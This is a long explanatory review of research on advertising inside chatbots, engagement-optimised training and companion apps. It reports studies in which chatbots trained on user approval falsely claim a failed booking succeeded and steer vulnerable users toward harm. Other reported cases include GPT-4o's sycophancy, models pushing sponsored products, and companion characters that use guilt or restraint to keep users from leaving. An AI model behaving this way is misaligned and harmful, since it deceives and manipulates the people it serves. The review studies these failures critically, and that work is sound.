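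The labels made participants trust the chatbot less, but many participants overlooked them. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and no more than four of 58 clicked on it to find out why they were seeing the advertisement. Participants were more likely to ask the chatbot to explain or remove the advertisements. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest putting advertising controls in the conversation, where users already look for help.

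How much the advertisements changed behaviour is less clear. A keyword search of the conversations found that 27 of the 119 people in the advertising groups asked about a promoted product, for example whether it was affordable. This shows some interest, but participants had nothing to buy. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) also reports that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. However, people are often poor judges of what has influenced them, and a chatbot that helps write a cover letter influences decisions even without advertising.

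The groups were also small, with about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising. The system advertised far more aggressively than a company probably would, putting an advertisement in every answer where one was even remotely relevant. Products came up an average of 7.87 times per conversation. Less frequent advertisements might annoy people less but also be harder to spot.

Most studies change an advertisement's placement, labelling and content together, although these are separate decisions. *LLMAdBench* (2026) sets out a way to separate them. Each test keeps the user's question, the answer and a matching advertisement the same while the placement changes, and people say which version they prefer. An advertisement at the end of an answer may interrupt less but also get less attention, so the version people prefer could be the one that sells least. A preference test can't measure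 how much an advertiser would lose by using that version.

Other researchers have tested how readily models promote products when their operators ask. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats the experiment and reports that a short request for a table from the user countered the sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

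A table may work because it gives each flight the same space and puts the prices side by side. This fits the book experiments, in which short or lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives were strongly associated with persuasion. But the flight experiments tested what models recommend, and people might not have bought a ticket at twice the price. A user also has to suspect a problem before asking for a table, and most participants in the book experiments did not.

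### How advertisements in ChatGPT work

Since 9 February 2026, ChatGPT has carried a different kind of advertisement, a labelled card that appears below the chatbot's answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only adults on the free version or on Go, a cheap subscription, see these cards. People on the free version can switch them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

The system that matches advertisements to conversations can also use data on which advertisements the user has clicked on or hidden. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a dedicated language model infers what the user wants from several messages before advertisers bid for the space in an auction. A person who mentions a wedding in one message and a budget in the next could therefore see an advertisement that suits both.

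OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules since the launch. At first it kept advertisements away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics. By August, it allowed some health and finance advertising and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In October, it was testing advertisements that appear while the user waits for an answer, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*. Advertising has also spread from the United States to eight other countries outside the European Union and, from late August, to Europe. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* points out that a search page has always had separate places for paid and unpaid links, whereas a chatbot "speaks with one voice".

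Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who sees these advertisements, and three of them describe the work for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). They ran a sock puppet audit, which uses invented users to test a system from the outside. Their 91 accounts represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. The accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about one advertisement for every 35 conversations.

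Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of an advertisement appearing, which compounds to about 18% lower odds for a neighbourhood with an income $10,000 higher. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but had too few accounts to rule one out.

The audit can't show why income mattered. OpenAI might have been targeting people by income, but advertisers' choices or differences between the simulated conversations could have produced the same pattern. The audit also can't show whether people on lower incomes are more likely to respond, because its simulated users couldn't buy anything.

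The amount of advertising in ChatGPT depends heavily on the subject of the conversation and probably on the date. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that ads were also becoming more common in retail conversations among Americans using ChatGPT on a desktop computer.

Most of the advertisements in the audit promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all were clearly separate from the answers on the screen. This fits OpenAI's promise to keep the two apart, but visual separation doesn't prove that advertising has no influence on the answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions on accounts with and without advertising and checking whether the answers favour companies that advertise.

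### What the advertisements earn

The best evidence on whether these advertisements sell anything comes from *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 study of online shops' sales records by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. A visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search advertisement, according to Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). About 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits and 1.17% of the Google visits led to a purchase.

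The "six times" in the headline combines two differences. A Google visit brought in 2.75 times as much revenue as a ChatGPT visit, and ChatGPT clicks also cost more. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that Kaiser and Schulze took the price of a ChatGPT click, $1.72, from the largest advertising account whose costs were public. At that price, a dollar of advertising brought in $0.52 from ChatGPT and $3.40 from Google. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's return. Prices can change, and this one comes from a single account, so revenue per visit is better evidence of how customers behaved.

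Of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% made no sales from ChatGPT advertisements. Purchases are rare, however, so an advertiser with few visitors could easily sell nothing. With 100 visitors and a 0.37% chance of a sale from each, an advertiser would have about a 69% chance of making no sales. At Google's higher sales rate, the chance would still be about 31%.

The two averages may also reflect people with different intentions. Someone who types "waterproof hiking boots size 9" into Google probably wants to buy boots, while someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a walk in the Lake District may click on a boot advertisement out of curiosity. The comparison shows what a visit is worth to a shop, but not how much either advertisement changed behaviour. Some Google customers would have bought the boots anyway, and some ChatGPT users may have returned to the shop later by another route.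 An experiment could measure the advertisements' effect by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing that group's total purchases with everyone else's.

*ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that, before ChatGPT introduced advertisements, 2.21% of visits from its unpaid links led to a purchase, six times the later rate for visits from its advertisements. The chatbot's recommendation may itself persuade people to buy. But people who click a link in an answer have often just spent several messages working out what to buy, so they would be more likely to make a purchase even without persuasion.

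Kaiser and Schulze had a stronger design for another question, whether advertising changed how people used the unpaid links. OpenAI introduced advertisements at different times in different countries, and the European Union had none until two days after the data ended. The researchers could therefore use the EU as a control group for 1,898 shops with nearly ten billion visits. They also compared unpaid visits from ChatGPT with unpaid visits from Google to the same shop in the same week, to account for sales and holidays. If visits from ChatGPT grew by 10% in the EU but only 3% in Canada over the same period, for example, advertising would be the likely cause of Canada's shortfall of about 6%.

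Unpaid visits fell by an estimated 6% to 8% after advertisements appeared in ChatGPT. The visitors who still came were as likely to buy as before. Some users may have clicked on an advertisement instead of a link in the answer, and others may have consulted ChatGPT less about shopping. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Both findings could be true, since people can follow fewer of a chatbot's links without trusting it less.

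The weak sales give OpenAI a reason to try more effective forms of advertising. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that it earns about $1 a year in advertising revenue from each free user and spends about $5 serving them. The company's projections for 2030 imply revenue of about $40 per free user. Schulze thinks advertisements could work better if they were integrated more closely into the answers, but that this could also undermine users' trust.

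The book experiments suggest how much a company might gain by letting advertising influence its chatbot's answers. Putting a sponsored book first made little difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot argued for it. An ad card below an answer is closer to the neutral arrangement, so its poor results so far are unsurprising. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* repeats the promise that advertising does not influence answers. The cards' poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would sell products if its operator broke such a promise.

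### When a shopping assistant helps

The book experiments only partly support the idea that a chatbot may sell more because it is more useful. Participants who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. The chatbots didn't seem to lead to better choices.

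Kaiser and Schulze's earlier study of unpaid links, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, compared 50,000 purchases that followed a ChatGPT link with 164 million from other sources, at 973 shops, according to Digiday. Visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than those from every other source except paid advertising on social media. But ChatGPT links did particularly well for complicated products that need comparison or guidance, according to Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT in E-Commerce*. Visitors from ChatGPT were also less likely to leave the shop's website at once, although they looked at fewer pages, which suggests that they had compared products before they arrived.

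The likelihood of a purchase rose over the period, while the average order became smaller. Kaiser and Schulze attribute the rise to people getting better at using chatbots. Adobe's figures, which von Hoffman cites, look much more favourable. In September 2026, visitors who came to American retail sites from AI services brought in 83% more revenue per visit than other visitors. The two results don't contradict each other, because Adobe covered a later period and AI services in general. Neither result shows that AI caused the purchases, because people choose whether to consult a chatbot.

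Retailers can measure how AI affects sales by giving it to some customers at random. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, did this in field experiments with millions of users and products at a large cross-border online retailer. They added generative AI to several parts of the business and compared sales with and without it. Sales rose in most cases, by up to 16.3%, but in some there was no detectable effect.

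The size of the increase depended on how much the AI added to what the retailer was already doing. An assistant helps a great deal when it answers a customer's midnight question that would otherwise get no reply, but slightly improving a good product description may change nothing. Tappin's point about comparisons applies here too, since the same assistant could look very effective in one shop and useless in another.

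These increases are the best evidence that AI can make people buy more, not just buy something different. The book experiments were unlikely to find this effect because everyone had to choose a book before deciding whether to keep it. In a real shop, most visitors leave without buying anything, so there are many more people a helpful answer could persuade to buy.

The range of up to 16.3% covers different uses of AI, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of a persuasive conversation. Fang and colleagues measured short-term sales, which would rise whether an assistant helped someone find the right size of coat or talked them into a coat they didn't need. Data on how often customers send coats back and whether they shop there again would help distinguish the two cases.

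## What happens when products are tuned to hold attention?

A retailer that judges an assistant only by short-term sales will keep the version that sells the most coats, including coats that customers didn't need. A company that judges its chatbot by how much people use it runs a similar risk. If it repeatedly keeps whichever version people use most, it can end up with a chatbot that wastes users' time, even if nobody intended that.

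### How engagement optimisation works

A company first chooses a measure, such as session length, the share of users who come back the next day or the number of thumbs-up clicks. Its engineers train a model to predict that measure from a conversation and a possible next reply, then adjust the chatbot to write replies with higher predicted values. In an A/B test, they give the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one and the process starts again.

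Meta has published a detailed account of this process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The researchers judged each release by its "breadth", which is how regularly the average user was active during the test week, and its "depth", which is how much the active users did.

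Neither measure can score a single reply, so the researchers needed substitutes. The main one was the judgement of paid annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging. The researchers also trained models on real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes. The system then generated several replies to each of many user messages, scored them and kept the best as training examples. A further round of training pushed the chatbot towards replies the annotators would probably prefer.

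Each A/B test lasted a week and typically gave each version to 10% of users. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These are relative increases, and Nie and colleagues don't give the starting levels. If the average user had been active two days a week, an 8.8% increase would mean roughly one extra active day every six weeks.

The other release shows that the process can fail even at its own goal. The preference model rated the release's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had become better at scoring well on predicted preferences, but not at satisfying people. The researchers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

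People may have talked more because the characters had improved. Over the same period, the share of replies that followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. An A/B test that measures only activity can't show whether people stayed for this reason or because the characters kept them talking against their wishes.

Suppose 1,000 people try each of two versions of a cooking chatbot. Version A gives the whole recipe at once, and its users send an average of four messages. Version B leaves out a step and offers to reveal "the trick that stops it sticking". This irritates 700 users, who each send a fifth message to get the missing step. The other 300 enjoy the chat and send ten messages each. Version B's average is 6.5 messages, 62.5% higher than version A's, so it wins a test based on message count, although 70% of its users would have preferred version A.

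The company has counted the irritated users' extra message as a success. It might discover its mistake by measuring how many people return after a month. But if no other app has such good recipes, the irritated users will keep coming back, and version B will look good on both measures.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicted engagement. Twitter's system, for example, predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of ranking gave people what they wanted.

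In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its ranking than with a chronological feed. On average, participants rated tweets from this ranking slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24).

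This is evidence of a real but limited conflict between engagement and what people say they want. Both differences in ratings are small, and across all tweets, engagement was a slightly better guide to people's wishes than recency. Participants also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, whereas someone scrolling through a feed ignores most of them. Some people may also say they don't want angry tweets because they are embarrassed to enjoy them.

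Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets, about 20 per person, by what each participant had said they wanted. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. A platform that ranked tweets this way might therefore make people's feeds more one-sided, though Twitter could have searched far more than 20 tweets for civil ones from the other side.

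### Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations

Chatbot companies were running similar experiments by early 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Chai, an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. GPT-J, a small language model by current standards, wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send.

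The researchers tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one. The third predicted whether both would happen. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
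|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer conversations made them longer. But of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most brought the fewest people back, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. Pressing the button for another reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so people may have had more reason to return when the chatbot avoided replies they were likely to reject.

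These increases are also relative, so if 10% of users had been active on day 30 without a reward model, the three versions would have raised that to about 11.2%, 12.5% and 13.0%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the paper is unfinished, with the letter X in place of some other results.

Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars, so the ratings were weak evidence of whether people were glad to have talked for longer.

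In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the use of heart reactions to train Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. New users who gave hearts more often were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. They then trained two versions of the assistant to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe, one with a small weight on hearts and the other with three times that weight.

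In a live test, the researchers compared the versions trained with a small and a larger weight on hearts against a third, trained in the same way but with no weight on hearts. The small weight brought 9.7% more hearts than no weight, and the larger weight 28% more. Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so even the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The assistant's tone also became noticeably more bubbly. In offline tests, both versions that gave weight to hearts scored lower on safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

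People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the assistant began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more hearts. Rewarding a chatbot for hearts may therefore teach it to say goodbye too readily, while rewarding it for longer conversations could encourage it to avoid goodbyes.

### Training on approval

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up without deserving it, although these clicks seem a safer target than session length because they at least express the user's opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far this could go by training small chatbots, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

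In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

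In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sound advice, but a few approved only when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model. A company that checked only its chatbot's average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

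The simulation made manipulation easier to learn than it might be in practice. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful advice and included a hint in their descriptions that they were gullible, although the chatbot also learned to target them without the hint. The study shows that training on user approval can produce manipulation aimed at a small minority, but not how often this happens in commercial products, which are also trained on other signals.

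A less extreme failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

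OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later.

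OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, which called it an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so the account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI suspected that saved memories about users made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did.

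In the cooking example, the company never asks its users whether they like the product. OpenAI did have its users' opinions from the A/B test, and they were favourable. But a person can like each flattering answer and still be worse off for acting on it, so asking for approval straight after a reply doesn't solve the problem.

### What companies say they measure

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign of success, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The company also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

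OpenAI tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because it regards this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are probably a better guide than session length, since a good tool can help someone quickly, but people can also return out of habit or attachment.

OpenAI also argued that its interests match its users', because people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe for a long time. That argument is weaker now that ChatGPT carries advertising. Subscribers pay the same however much they use ChatGPT, but every additional conversation is another chance to show an advertisement.

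Meta's researchers are more direct about what they optimise. Nie and colleagues call engagement the goal of their work on characters, although they also monitored safety and did not release models that failed safety checks. Outsiders cannot use either company's publications to check what its products are optimised for today. *WaLLM* (2025), which tested features such as suggested follow-up questions in a WhatsApp chatbot, notes that commercial chatbots' engagement strategies are largely proprietary.

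### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

It is hard to tell from the length of a conversation whether someone wanted to stay, but a goodbye makes their wishes much clearer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) therefore studies how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

People said goodbye to the chatbot instead of just closing the window in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest.

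The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none.

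Leaving out Flourish, this comes to 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Including Flourish's 200 replies can't account for it, because that would lower the share to 31%. The 37.4% figure matches the published counts for each app, but it weights the five apps equally, so it isn't the share of manipulative replies that users as a whole receive.

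Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that works against its user's intentions. A familiar example is a shop that makes people click "No, I like paying full price" to refuse an offer. De Freitas and colleagues extended the idea to conversation by sorting the manipulative replies into six types:

- **Premature exit** suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
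- **Pressure to respond** pushes the user to answer a question.
- **Fear of missing out** hints at something the user will miss by leaving.
- **Restraint** suggests that the user can't leave without permission, for example by describing the character grabbing their arm.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** means carrying on as if the user had not said it.

The two judges nearly always agreed, so they applied these categories consistently, but it is more debatable whether everything in them counts as manipulation. The most common type was premature exit, and many friends say "Leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. A character that claims to need the user to stay is a clearer case, because it relies on guilt about a harm that the user has no good reason to believe in.

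The audit also can't show that companies designed these replies to keep people talking. A model might have learned to produce clingy replies from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded longer conversations. Some of the apps also let users create their own characters. De Freitas and colleagues don't determine the cause, but Flourish shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without any of these tactics.

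### Why people stayed, and what it cost

To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Participants then had to send a goodbye from a short list. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for staying but weren't told about it beforehand.

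In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these responses in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results with those of the audit. Its second column gives the percentage of manipulative replies that used each tactic, and some used more than one.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
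|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70.0 |

All five messages kept people in the chat for longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio sounds enormous because the starting point was low. After a friendly farewell, participants sent an average of about 0.25 further messages. The "one more thing" message added a little over three messages and 82 seconds per person.

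Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75.4% of them participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring Jessie, and 15% objected. An app that measures engagement by counting messages would include replies such as "You can't stop me", just as the cooking company counted its users' irritation as success.

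The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, then tested whether those feelings statistically explained the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was associated with more messages and words after all five tactics, but not with more time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick rebuke and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

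A further experiment with 1,160 people supported the curiosity explanation. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 compared with a neutral farewell, but did not clearly change how much people expected to enjoy further conversation. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. Curiosity is still only a likely explanation, because the researchers randomised which message people saw, not how they felt. Participants also rated their feelings after the chat, so those who had stayed might have inferred that they had been curious.

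Some tactics risked losing the company users. Restraint and emotional neglect raised people's intention to quit by more than 24 points, and pressure to respond raised it by almost 15. The hint and the remark about leaving early had no clear effect. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they weren't noticeably more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it.

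This experiment may have underestimated how much the hint made people want to quit, because it compared the hint with a curt neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now". People might have been less inclined to quit after a warm farewell. Participants were also reacting to a few lines on a screen. Someone who had used an app for a year might forgive a clingy message, or might get tired of hints that never lead to anything.

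Still, the pattern suggests how A/B testing could spread manipulation without anyone planning it. A company that tracked time spent and cancellations might drop the line about grabbing the user's arm because it drives people away. It would have no such reason to drop the hint, which was the most effective tactic and the least likely to make people want to quit.

### Does a longer goodbye become a lasting change?

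These experiments show that a single sentence can make someone stay longer. Each participant heard only one goodbye and the researchers didn't follow them up, so the experiments don't show whether it changes how much people use an app over time.

By a rough estimate, the delay adds very little to the time a daily user already spends on the app. Suppose someone talks to a companion once a day and says goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, roughly the range De Freitas and colleagues found. If the app answered every goodbye with the hint and always gained another 82 seconds, this would add between one and two hours of use over a year. For a person who said goodbye half the time, it would add about four hours.

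The effect in real use could be smaller or larger. People would probably become less curious after many unrewarding "one more thing" messages. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone who needed to sleep. But they had known Jessie for only a few minutes. Guilt had no detectable effect on them, but it might matter a great deal to someone who had confided in the same character for months.

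The harm also depends on the time of day, since an extra minute hardly matters at lunchtime but could lead to another hour of conversation at two in the morning. The experiment cut off any further chat after ten minutes, so it could not have detected many of these longer conversations.

Chai's month-long test is better evidence that tuning a chatbot can change people's habits. Irvine and colleagues assigned users to different versions and found that more were still active on day 30 when a reward model chose the replies. But the version that brought back the most people was also designed to avoid replies they would reject. Some of the extra users probably returned because their conversations were better, which is what a company hopes for when it improves its product.

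## Does repeated use create attachment or dependence?

Chai's month-long test measured only how many people came back. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how people felt about a chatbot and whether they would miss it. They paid about 2,000 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, describes experiences it can't have had, gradually reveals more about itself and shows an interest in the user's life. At the other extreme, the chatbot was cold and formal.

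### Making a model warmer from the inside

The obvious way to make a chatbot friendly is to ask for friendliness in its system prompt, but users can partly undo that by asking for a different manner. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained one more list, called a steering vector, which makes the replies warmer when the software adds it at a particular layer and colder when the software subtracts it:

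new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the steering vector is added to the list. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the list were only (3, 5) and the steering vector were (0.4, −0.2). Then λ = 1 would give (3.4, 4.8), λ = 0.5 would give (3.2, 4.9) and λ = −1 would give (2.6, 5.2).

To train the vector, the researchers used nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant reply to the same message. They adjusted only the vector, not the model, until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the vector's strength increased, while its replies remained coherent.

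The steering also persisted when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given their personality through a prompt.

However, the model's average score on sycophancy tests also rose with the dose of the vector, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its warmer chatbots were probably more flattering too, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be due to flattery.

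### Who talked to which chatbot

Of the 2,028 adults who joined the month-long study, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. The study randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. It also randomly assigned people to talk about either their own lives and feelings or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

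In a second study, 1,506 people had one conversation and, about a month later, answered further questions. They came from the same pool of volunteers as the people in the first study, but were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Neither study had a group that used no chatbot, so the randomised results only compare warm chatbots with cold ones.

### What happened over the month

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (doses of 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. People didn't find the relationship-seeking chatbots any more helpful.

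The researchers measured separation distress, a sign of attachment, by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. On average, the warm chatbots raised it by 6.0 points out of 100. They also raised participants' sense of being understood by 10.3 points, and changed how freely people disclosed personal matters and how much they relied on the chatbot between sessions by less than three points each.

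Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI company in future all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that keeps describing its own feelings may put people off in the same way. The researchers also had a language model score the replies of 100 commercial and open models. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28, so developers who made their models somewhat warmer would bring them closer to the most attractive dose.

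Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week, or nearly six points between the first week and the fourth. Kirk and colleagues call these percentage points, but they are points on a rating scale, not the share of users who became distressed. The weekly rise is an average across all versions of the chatbot, including the coldest. Each extra unit of dose added 0.61 points to it, which implies a rise of roughly 2.5 points a week at a dose of 1 and 1.3 at a dose of −1. People also felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and this feeling declined faster with the warmer versions.

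By the end, people who had talked to a warm chatbot rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with conversations about policy. In the single-conversation study, neither warmth nor emotional conversation had a clear effect a month later.

To get evidence that did not depend on ratings, the researchers also told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, even though the pay was fixed and the extra time was unpaid. The rate was highest with a moderately warm chatbot, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so there was no clear overall difference between warm and cold.

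Participants in the month-long study said goodbye more often than those in the single-conversation study. Kirk and colleagues describe them as twice as likely to do so, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies that about 28% did after one conversation, so the month-long group was about 1.6 times as likely. People who agree to a month of daily conversations may also differ from people who agree to a single conversation.

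Participants clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. It moved their view of the chatbot only three points from "tool" towards "friend", compared with 14.5 points for warmth. Because participants were randomly assigned a chatbot with or without memory, this partly answers whether long-term memory gives a chatbot more influence, but a month of short conversations doesn't give a chatbot much to remember. The researchers also tested whether the chatbots could persuade people to give to charity, and plan to publish those results separately.

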